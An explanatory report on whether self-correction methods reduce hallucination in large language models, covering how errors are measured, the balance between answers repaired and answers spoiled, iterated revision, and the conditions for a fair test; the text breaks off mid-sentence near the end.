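# Self-correction in large language models and whether it reduces hallucination

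## What hallucination and self-correction mean

Large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Self-correction is the common name for methods that use feedback on a model's output to repair that output or the model itself. Researchers disagree about whether these methods reduce hallucination, partly because they define both terms differently and count errors in different ways.

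### How a false word shapes the text after it

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare name may take several. At each step, the model uses the user's request and its own unfinished answer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, without ever deleting earlier tokens.

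Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Odile Verstraken, an imaginary Belgian botanist, born in Ghent in 1931, who studied mosses and never won a prize. The model writes: "Odile Verstraken, born in Ghent in 1931, was a Belgian marine biologist. Her surveys of coral reefs in the Red Sea won her a national science prize in 1974." The first error is the word "marine". Once that word is in the context, coral reefs become a likely continuation and mosses an unlikely one, because text about marine biologists usually goes on to discuss the sea. The later false claims fit the first, which makes the passage more convincing than a single stray error would be. The model can write "that was wrong" later, but the false word stays in the context unless another procedure removes it.

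In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked each claim in biographies written by three AI systems of the time. Consistent with this account, Wikipedia supported claims less often the later they appeared in the text. The researchers think this is likely because errors propagate, as in the example, and because biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear more often in the training data. The pattern alone does not show how much each contributes.

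*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to fitting a model to the statistics of language. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, and for each person 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. Writing one token at a time does not explain hallucination by itself, since, as the paper points out, human speakers also produce one word at a time.

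### What counts as a hallucination

In this report, a hallucination is a claim that a model states as fact but that is either false or unsupported by a source given to the model. This definition covers two rather different failures.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of a false statement about the world. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

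Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate the other failure with an invented news article. The article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the model's summary states that the company exceeded expectations. A reader can catch this error from the article alone. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) call errors like the birthday one factuality hallucinations and errors like the summary one faithfulness hallucinations.

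A reasoning slip is a different kind of error. "The train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 16:05" starts from correct facts but adds them up wrongly; the answer is 16:15. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a widely used survey, lists hallucination separately from unfaithful reasoning, where a conclusion does not follow from the steps before it. The distinction matters for self-correction because careful rereading is enough to expose the train error but cannot reveal that Verstraken studied mosses. Many self-correction experiments use mathematics and puzzles, so their results apply only partly to factual claims.

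The line between hallucinations and other errors is not always clear. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They class this as a hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt, though one could as easily call it a miscount.

Papers also use the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but they define them differently. In the older usage that Liu and colleagues trace, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a statement that the source cannot confirm but that may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or outside reality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes and finds no unified one. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes further than most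 and classes even a true statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it. Under the definition used here, a guess that happens to be true is not a hallucination if the model had no source to follow, but a true sentence in a summary is one if the original article does not contain it. Intrinsic self-correction, discussed below, is unrelated to intrinsic hallucination.

Liu and colleagues try to bring order to this by asking what a claim is false relative to. Give a model the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", ask where Holmes lives, and suppose it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries may call that a hallucination; a researcher who works on general question answering may not. Their remedy is to specify a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that the model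 can see, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim $c$ in an output $y$, written in response to an input $x$, then comes out true, false or unknown, and

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ in } y \text{ has } T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false},$$

where $T_{W,P}$ is the function that assigns the verdict. This is narrower than the usage adopted here in one respect, since a detail that the source merely fails to mention can be "unknown" for Liu and colleagues, and so no hallucination. Their practical point stands either way. An announcement that some technique reduces hallucinations by 40% means little until one knows the reference.

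The words "states as fact" exclude hedged claims, such as "possibly a marine biologist", because the hedge warns the reader. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong, but a reader can't safely trust an answer just because it lacks one.

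### Model, critic and refiner

Pan and colleagues divide self-correction into three roles, a language model, a critic and a refiner, which they compare to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. The language model turns an input $x$ into an output $\hat{y}$. The critic evaluates both and returns feedback $c$, which may be a score or a written comment on what is wrong. The refiner uses $x$, $\hat{y}$ and $c$ to produce a revised output $y_{new}$, though in some methods it alters the language model instead. A single model can fill all three roles under different prompts. The survey then sorts methods by when the feedback is applied, and the outcome for Verstraken's biography is quite different at each stage.

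Training-time correction would not change the existing biography. The model writes about many people, the critic scores the results, and the developers adjust the model's weights (the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour) to make high-scoring texts more probable. When next asked for Verstraken's biography, the model might then call her a botanist, if its training data contained that fact. It might just as well produce a shorter text, or a statement that it has no reliable information about her. Ordinary users of a closed commercial model cannot make this kind of correction because it requires access to the weights.

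In generation-time correction, the critic checks the text while the model is still writing it. As soon as the model finishes the first sentence, the critic flags "marine biologist" as wrong, and the refiner replaces it with "botanist". The model continues from the corrected sentence, so it probably never mentions coral reefs. The drawback is that the critic has to judge an incomplete response. Liangming Pan, interviewed for *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM, says accurate feedback is the hardest part, especially when it has to come before the response is complete.

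Post-hoc correction revises the finished text without changing the model's weights. The critic can see both sentences, which makes it easier to detect that the claims about the reefs, the Red Sea and the prize all depend on the first error. The refiner should then correct or remove all of them. A careless refiner might change only the profession, leaving a botanist surveying coral, or replace Ghent with Bruges and make a correct claim false. Because the weights are unchanged, the model may well call the person a marine biologist again the next time someone asks.

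At any of these stages, the feedback can come from the model itself or from elsewhere. Pan and colleagues call the first kind self-feedback, where the same model is prompted to judge its own text. External feedback comes from search results, reference works, other models, or tools such as an interpreter that runs code and reports errors. If the model wrote "marine biologist" because its training gave it no better answer, self-feedback still relies on that training, while an encyclopedia entry adds the missing fact.

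Intrinsic self-correction is revision that relies only on the model's own knowledge and first answer. The distinction matters because, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, an improvement that depends on outside feedback does not show that a model can recognise and repair its own mistakes. They add that strong models, especially newer ones, may already revise their work while reasoning towards a first answer, which leaves less for a separate round of revision to correct.

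### Where the definitions of self-correction part

Pan and colleagues define self-correction broadly, to include training and methods that sample many complete answers and let a critic pick the best. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it much more narrowly, as refining a response during inference, when the model is in use. The survey covers training only where it prepares a model to give feedback or to revise. It excludes generate-and-rank, in which a critic picks the best of several answers, and self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. Kamoi and colleagues argue that neither method refines a response and that both assume the model already produces the right answer reasonably often. As part of their wider rules for fair tests, they treat these methods as competitors that self-correction should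 beat.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) sorts methods a third way, into intrinsic, external and fine-tuned. This mixes two criteria, the source of the feedback and the use of extra training, even though a fine-tuned model may revise with or without outside help.

Both survey teams have a point. In this report, self-correction means any procedure that uses feedback on a model's own output to change that output, or to change the model so that it errs less. This includes training, because leaving it out would exclude some of the most direct attempts to reduce hallucination. It also includes choosing between candidate sentences while the model is still writing, since the choice affects what it writes next. It excludes choosing among complete answers, because that changes none of them, and a vote cannot correct the error if every sample calls Verstraken a marine biologist.

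### How researchers count false claims

A long answer is rarely all true or all false. Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so even a sentence is too large a unit for a simple verdict. Their measure, FActScore, breaks a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a chosen body of knowledge. For a text $y$ with the set of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

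$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}.$$

FActScore measures factual precision, the share of the claims in a text that are true or supported. A model's score is the average of this share, $f(y)$, over the prompts it answers. Verstraken's biography breaks into perhaps eight claims: that she was Belgian, was born in Ghent, was born in 1931, was a marine biologist, surveyed coral reefs, worked in the Red Sea, won a national prize, and won it in 1974. Three are true, so the biography scores 37.5%.

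Min and colleagues had people do this work for biographies of 183 real people, using Wikipedia as the source. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. These systems date from 2023 and their scores are out of date, but the method is still used and still has the same weaknesses.

One weakness is that saying less can raise the score. Deleting the second sentence of the Verstraken biography doubles the score to 75% but corrects nothing, since the text still calls her a marine biologist. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not account for recall, meaning how much of the relevant information a text covers, or penalise a model for declining to answer (ChatGPT declined for 14.2% of the people, InstructGPT for 0.5%). They advise researchers to report the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the score.

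The formula also gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. It assumes that support is never debatable and that the source does not contradict itself. *DecMetrics* (2025) observes that two models that split the same text into different numbers of claims will arrive at different scores. Merging the last two claims about Verstraken into "won a national prize in 1974" raises her biography's score from 37.5% to 43%, although the text is the same. Splitting can also change the meaning, as when "she is said to have won a prize" becomes "she won a prize".

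Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version in which a language model uses retrieved passages to judge each fact. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human evaluators' overall scores, though they were not necessarily as accurate on single facts. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a weaker model did, but it tended to accept unsupported ones and so overestimated the overall score. The weaker model's mistakes were more balanced, so its overall score was closer. Such mistakes can cancel out in an overall score, but they still matter when a critic has to identify which claims are false.

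Later tools keep the same basic procedure of splitting, searching and checking. SAFE replaces Wikipedia with Google Search, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that it takes five processing steps for each fact, in answers that often contain hundreds of facts. VeriScore checks only claims that evidence could settle, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) combines all the steps in a single call to a specially trained model. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, still find that splitting goes too far, changes meanings and removes context that the checker needs. Their system judges simple sentences whole and examines the parts only of complex ones.

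Short-answer tests avoid the splitting problem by asking questions with one brief correct answer. In SimpleQA, a well-known example, a language model compares each response with a reference answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is in error. Because a model can be right, be wrong or decline to answer, there is more than one way to measure how much it hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article that shares its title with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives SimpleQA results for two models from 2025. The last two rows below are calculated from its figures by division.

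| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher. The "wrong" row gives the share of all questions that end in a false answer, which OpenAI calls the hallucination rate. The bottom row gives how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer. Two models can have the same score on one of these measures and very different scores on the other. For example, a model that answers 95% of questions correctly and guesses at all the rest gives false answers to 5% of questions. A model that answers half correctly, guesses at a tenth of the remainder and declines the others also gives false answers to 5%, but its guessing rate is 10% rather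 than 100%.

The guessing rate is also only a proxy for how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, because lucky guesses are counted as knowledge and correct answers that the grader misreads are counted as guesses.

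## How to tell whether a revision helped

The measures described so far score a single set of answers. Judging a revision requires comparing the answers before and after it, and most papers do this by subtracting one accuracy from the other. But a revision can make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones, and the difference in accuracy does not show how often each happened.

### Corrections and corruptions

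Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises its answers, and the experimenter marks both versions by the same rule. Let $p_0$ be the share of right answers before the revision and $p_1$ the share after it. The correction rate $c$ is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right. The corruption rate $\gamma$ is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. The right answers at the end are those that were right and stayed right, $p_0(1-\gamma)$ of all questions, plus those that were wrong and became right, $(1-p_0)c$. Subtracting $p_0$ from this sum gives

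$$p_1 - p_0 = (1-p_0)c - p_0\gamma.$$

A revision that repairs 30% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many answers were right to begin with. If the model starts with 80 right answers in 100, it repairs 6 of the 20 errors and spoils 4 right answers, so accuracy rises to 82%. If it starts with 95, there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. It then repairs an average of 1.5 errors and spoils 4.75 right answers, so accuracy falls to 91.75%.

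Gains and losses balance when

$$\frac{c}{\gamma} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the ratio of right to wrong answers is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will therefore lose accuracy even if it repairs every error.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tracked individual answers through one round of intrinsic self-correction in 29 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B initially got only 17.4% right on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell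 by 1.1 points. Because it started with 89.3% right, it had to correct wrong answers at 8.4 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones to break even, and it corrected them at only 6.4 times that rate.

The number of right answers can also stay nearly the same whether revision changes almost nothing or repairs about as many answers as it spoils. In Zhang's records, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, because the procedure almost always kept the first answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216, but it had corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results, uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. For 27 against 31, that probability is about 70%, so the small loss is no evidence of harm. For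 Llama-3.1-70B, which corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159, it is about 3%.

### What the totals leave out

Reitich had two models solve the same 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then again with each other's worked solutions provided. The same calculation applies here, although this is not quite revision because neither model was asked to criticise an answer.

| | Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solutions | Mistral, given Llama 3.2's solutions |
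|---|---|---|
| Right before | 419 (83.8%) | 173 (34.6%) |
| Wrong answers made right | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) |
| Right answers made wrong | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |
| Right after | 337 (67.4%) | 426 (85.2%) |

The different starting points explain only part of the contrast. With Mistral's two rates, Llama 3.2 would have gained about 8 points even from its high start. It lost 16 points because it often followed the model helping it, which was usually wrong.

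Reitich concludes that the rates describe a whole set-up (the task, the instruction, the material supplied and the marking rule) rather than a fixed property of the model. Another of the experiments supports this. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 computer programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 if it saw only the task and the program, and 100 if it also saw material written by Mistral. Instructions matter too. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful instructions to switch answers added more newly wrong answers than newly corrected ones.

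Many papers publish only the total number of right answers before and after revision, which isn't enough to work out how many answers the model repaired or spoiled. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after intrinsic self-correction. The model spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so it repaired between 0 and 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. That puts the corruption rate between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

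### Repeated rounds

A system can revise its answers more than once. If the two rates stay fixed, accuracy after round $t$ is

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\gamma) + (1-p_{t-1})c = c + (1-c-\gamma)\,p_{t-1}.$$

Setting $p_t$ equal to $p_{t-1}$ gives the one accuracy that a further round does not change:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+\gamma}.$$

With $c=0.30$ and $\gamma=0.05$, $p^*$ is 85.7%. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from $p^*$ by $1-c-\gamma$, here 0.65. Over three rounds, a model that starts at 80% accuracy goes to 82%, 83.3% and 84.1%, while one that starts at 95% goes to 91.75%, 89.6% and 88.3%. With more rounds, both approach 85.7%. At that accuracy, each round still repairs about 4.3 of every 100 answers and spoils about 4.3 others.

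Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, write the same result as

$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t(Upp - Acc_0).$$

They use the probability that a model keeps a right answer, $CL = 1-\gamma$, and the probability that it repairs a wrong one, $CS = c$. Their $Upp = CS/(1-CL+CS)$ is the same as $p^*$, and their $\alpha = CL-CS$ is the factor $1-c-\gamma$. They call $Upp$ an upper bound, which is right for a model that starts below it, but if a model starts above $Upp$, its accuracy falls to that level.

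They estimated the formula's rates from a single round and used it to predict accuracy over five rounds, for selected pairings of eight models with eight datasets. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. They also forced Llama 3 8B to start from accuracies between 0% and 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same final value each time. When they prompted the model with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, accuracy fell round by round. They argue that such a prompt makes the model abandon correct answers, which pushes $Upp$ below the starting accuracy.

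Fixed rates are more plausible for one question than for a whole test. Yang and colleagues feed only the latest answer back to the model, so its chance of correcting a wrong answer to a given question should not depend on how many rounds have passed. But across many questions, the model corrects the easy errors first, and the repair rate falls. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 errors. The model has a 60% chance per round of repairing each of 10 errors, never repairs the other 10, and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. On average, the first round repairs 6 of the 20 errors, a rate of 30%. The second starts with 14 errors, of which only 4 are repairable, and repairs 2.4, a rate of 17%. Accuracy can never exceed 90%, although a fixed repair rate of 30% would take it toward 100%.

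Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but other experiments fit the formula less well. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models up to three rounds to repair wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat levelled off after the first round with 6 of its 30 errors repaired, whereas a steady 20% per round would have repaired about 15. The weaker GPT-3.5 kept improving and repaired 114 of 168. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while many of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes. This is plausible, though the models classified their own errors and 30 errors is a small sample. If Li is right, accurate models need a higher ratio of correction to corruption, and their remaining errors are also harder to repair.

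*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models over up to three rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first. When the researchers accepted every revision, the smaller model kept improving, but the larger one peaked in the second round and dropped slightly in the third. If the rates are fixed and $c+\gamma$ is below 1, accuracy can only move in one direction. The drop is small enough to be noise, but if it is real, at least one of the rates changed.

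Rates measured on one set of questions may also fail to predict accuracy on another. Reitich estimated them by having Mistral receive Llama 3.2's solutions to a mix of arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. On new sets that contained only one level, predictions of final accuracy were off by 7.1 points on average with the overall rates and by 3.8 with separate rates for each level. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) derives the same break-even point for teams of AI agents and adds a similar condition, that the threshold applies to a different starting population only if the rates do too.

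### When a claim can disappear

Changing a short answer either corrects it or makes it wrong, unless the model declines to answer. In a longer text, a revision can also delete a false claim without supplying the true one. A count of hallucinations therefore needs to record deletion as a third outcome.

Imagine a set of biographies with 70 true claims and 30 false ones. A revision does the following:

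| | Of 70 true claims | Of 30 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 61 | 12 |
| Changed | 2 became false | 6 became true |
| Deleted | 7 | 12 |

The revised text has $61+6=67$ true claims and $12+2=14$ false ones. Factual precision rose from 70% to 83%, and the number of false claims fell by more than half. But the text also has three fewer true claims than before, and the revision deleted twice as many false claims as it corrected.

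In general, let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of true and false claims at the start, and let $d_T$ and $d_F$ be the shares of each that the revision deletes. Then

$$T' = T(1-\gamma-d_T) + Fc, \qquad F' = F(1-c-d_F) + T\gamma,$$

and the new precision is $T'/(T'+F')$. In the example, $c$ is 20%, $\gamma$ is 2.9%, $d_F$ is 40% and $d_T$ is 10%. If the revision adds wholly new claims, the experimenter has to count those separately.

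These four rates cannot be calculated from the precision, or even from the final numbers of true and false claims. A different revision could reach the same 67 true claims and 14 false ones, and the same precision of 83%, just by deleting 16 false claims and 3 true ones, without correcting any errors.

Deleting the claims a critic flags can raise precision even when the critic is poor, as long as those claims are false more often than the claims in the text as a whole. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) had a language model check the claims in a set of answers against the source documents. They judged this critic against unsupported passages that people had already marked. Of the 6,921 claims they could locate in the marked answers, 1,206 were unsupported. The critic flagged 1,035 of these, but it also flagged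 1,549 supported claims, so 60% of its flags were wrong. Deleting everything it flagged would still raise precision from 82.6% to 96.1%, but it would also remove 27% of the supported claims, a loss that precision does not measure.

A revision can also make a true claim false, and this error is easy to miss if the critic that guides the revision also scores it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited such a system by hand. One model answered questions about heart disease, a second checked each claim against medical guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that failed. Of the 606 claims flagged in the first pass, only 284 were real hallucinations, so counting every flag would have roughly doubled the apparent number caught. Most of the other flags were the checker's mistakes. The researchers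 estimate that the system cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but the revision had introduced 35% of the genuine errors that remained in the final answers.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) proposes a score for short questions called Hallucination F1, which accounts for lost correct answers. It combines precision, the share of given answers that are right, with recall, the share of questions the model can answer correctly that it still answers. Recall falls when the altered model refuses a question that the original model got right. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. It improves on precision alone but does not measure corrections separately. In the example above, the revision that corrected six errors would score about 86%, while the one that only deleted claims would score about 89% because it lost fewer true claims. To show whether self-correction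 corrects anything, there is no good substitute for publishing the counts themselves.

### Conditions for a fair test

Full counts can still mislead if the experiment gives revision an unfair advantage. Kamoi and colleagues found such advantages in many early papers, and three conditions on their checklist matter most here. An experiment should avoid oracle labels, start from the best first answer the model can reasonably give, and compare revision with other methods that use a similar amount of computation.

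An oracle label indicates whether an answer is right. If the system uses it to revise only wrong answers, the corruption rate is zero and the change in accuracy is $(1-p_0)c$, which cannot be negative. The revision that lowered a model's accuracy from 95% to 91.75% would then appear to raise it to 96.5%. In Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4, the number of right answers rose from 191 to 195 with labels but fell to 183 without them. Reitich notes that the four extra right answers must be four corrections, since the procedure left right answers alone.

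The advantage grows over several rounds, and in Yang and colleagues' formula, accuracy tends to 100% when $\gamma$ is zero. On a test with four options per question, a program that guesses at random could also reach 100% by trying a new option whenever the label marked the last one wrong. It would need at most three revisions per question. Kamoi and colleagues found oracle labels in two well-known methods from 2023. RCI used the true answers to decide when to stop revising, and Reflexion used them in one experiment to write the feedback. Li used the true answers to select wrong solutions and tested only those, so the reported correction rates measure how often a model can repair a known error, but not whether revising every solution would improve overall accuracy.

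A weak first answer inflates the result by lowering $p_0$, which leaves more errors to repair and fewer right answers to spoil. Suppose a careful prompt would give 80% accuracy and a careless one gives 60%. With the same rates as before, revision lifts the careless version to 69%. A paper could report this as a nine-point gain, even though the better prompt would have scored eleven points higher without revision. Kamoi and colleagues found an example in Self-Refine, an influential method from 2023. In its dialogue task, the first prompt called for a reply that was "not interesting" and "not very engaging", and the feedback prompt then called for replies to be scored on how interesting and engaging they were. Llama-3.1-8B's starting score of 17.4% in Zhang's study is also suspiciously low for school mathematics, so part of the 25.5-point gain may reflect a poor first attempt.

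The same condition applies to outside information. The RARR system searched the web when revising an answer but not when writing the first one. Its results can show whether the final text is good, but not whether revision improves on a first answer written with the same search results. Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tools that run code, since there is nothing to run until the model has written a program. If researchers train a model to revise, they should also train the model that writes the first answer, as far as possible.

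Computation matters because revision uses a lot of it. Three rounds, each with one call for feedback and one for rewriting, take seven calls to the model including the first answer. The same seven calls could produce seven independent answers for a vote (self-consistency) or for a critic to choose from. If revision takes a model from 80% to 82% but a vote among seven answers would reach 84%, revision is the worse choice even though it improved the first answer. Reitich's experiment shows how much a missing comparison can matter. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when given solutions written by Llama 3.2, which had scored 83.8% on the same problems by itself. Using Llama's answers alone would have achieved nearly all of the gain.

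Unfair tests can also make revision look worse than it is. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask researchers who report failures to use strong revision prompts and to state when they have left out tools a real user would have. They also recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a poor final score came from a critic that missed the errors or a refiner that could not repair them.

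## Whether a model can recognise its own errors

A model must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to benefit from revising them without outside feedback. The usual argument for self-correction assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one, that a model can therefore recognise errors in text it has just written, and that it can repair the errors it recognises. How well these assumptions hold depends heavily on the task, and all three are weakest for recalled facts, which matter most for hallucination.

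### Where checking is easier than producing

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes, but filling in the grid takes a search, often with false starts. The same is true of 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets many variables to true or false to satisfy a long list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and holds if at least one of them has its required value. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, while every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

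The advantage is smaller in arithmetic, but a checker can often use a different calculation. In the earlier train example, subtracting the 95-minute journey from the supposed arrival time of 16:05 gives a departure time of 14:30 instead of 14:40, which reveals the error without repeating the original sum.

A model can only check a recalled fact, such as the claim that Odile Verstraken was a marine biologist, by using the same weights that produced it. There are two partial exceptions. The model's claims may contradict each other, as when it says someone won a prize after dying. Models also sometimes get a fact wrong in a list but right when asked about it separately, and the revision method Chain-of-Verification makes use of this.

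Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the premise with 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The models solved problems and also judged solutions, both their own and those of other models. To measure how useful a judge is, the researchers imagined a system that keeps drawing new answers until the judge accepts one. If the solver is right with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the gain in accuracy is

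$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b} - p.$$

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers. If the judge also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, accuracy among accepted answers rises to 69%. If it accepts only 20% of them, accuracy rises to 87%. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate adds nothing. This system never revises an answer, but the gain in accuracy measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, an ability that self-correction also requires.

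Judges helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems. They helped less on tests of common sense, social science and natural science. Lu and colleagues explain that checking an answer on these tests takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, and they connect this with an earlier finding by Song and colleagues that models could improve their own answers to Sudoku but not to questions of factual recall. The knowledge tests used short exam questions, so they are weak evidence of how well a judge would check a biography full of separate claims.

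Matrix multiplication also gave small gains, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. A shortcut does exist, since multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector quickly exposes most wrong products, but it helps only if the model uses it. Otherwise the model has to redo the whole calculation.

### A model as the judge of its own answers

Even when an answer is easy to check, a model may be an unusually poor judge of its own work. Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models judged their own answers, and the largest when the judge came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and related models, and slightly fewer of those from unrelated models.

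The researchers also measured how similar the solutions from pairs of models were. The more similar the solutions, the more often the judge accepted wrong answers. This makes sense if a misreading that leads a model to a wrong answer also makes that answer look right when the model rereads it.

Another likely reason is that some models have already checked their answers. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. An error in a Qwen3 answer has usually survived one round of checking by the same model, so a second round has less chance of finding it. Consistent with this, the further training that turns a base model into a reasoning model made the Qwen models much better at solving problems and better at judging other families' answers,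 but worse at judging their own.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested self-judgement within a full correction loop. Eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters answered reasoning questions, judged their own answers and reworked the ones they rejected. For the judging step, the researchers tried a single verdict and three ways of combining nine.

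| When the system reworks an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single verdict is "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine verdicts is "wrong" | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine are "wrong" | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine are "wrong" | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

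By the break-even formula given earlier, a correction rate of 6.2% and a corruption rate of 10.9% help only a model that starts below about 36% accuracy. Requiring a unanimous verdict lowers both rates almost in proportion, so the break-even point barely changes, at about 37%. This calculation is rough because the rates are averages over very different models and tests, but it suggests that taking more votes changes how strict the judge is without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models also became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds. Samanta and colleagues obtained a net gain after adding a safeguard that restores the first answer if the model rejects a solution but cannot find the error, or if it runs out of attempts.

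The first column of that table would be hard to interpret without the second, as a test by Li shows. Li asked three older models to judge their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of them wrong, DeepSeek-Chat 57% and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. Because every solution in the test was wrong, a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether GPT-3.5 could tell wrong solutions from correct ones or just tended to reject solutions.

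### When the error seems to come from someone else

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to apply knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error into text labelled as the model's own or as the user's. In one version, the model continues an unfinished reply that already claims 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim appears in the user's message and the model replies to it. If the model corrects the user but not itself, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure.

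Tsui defines the blind spot as

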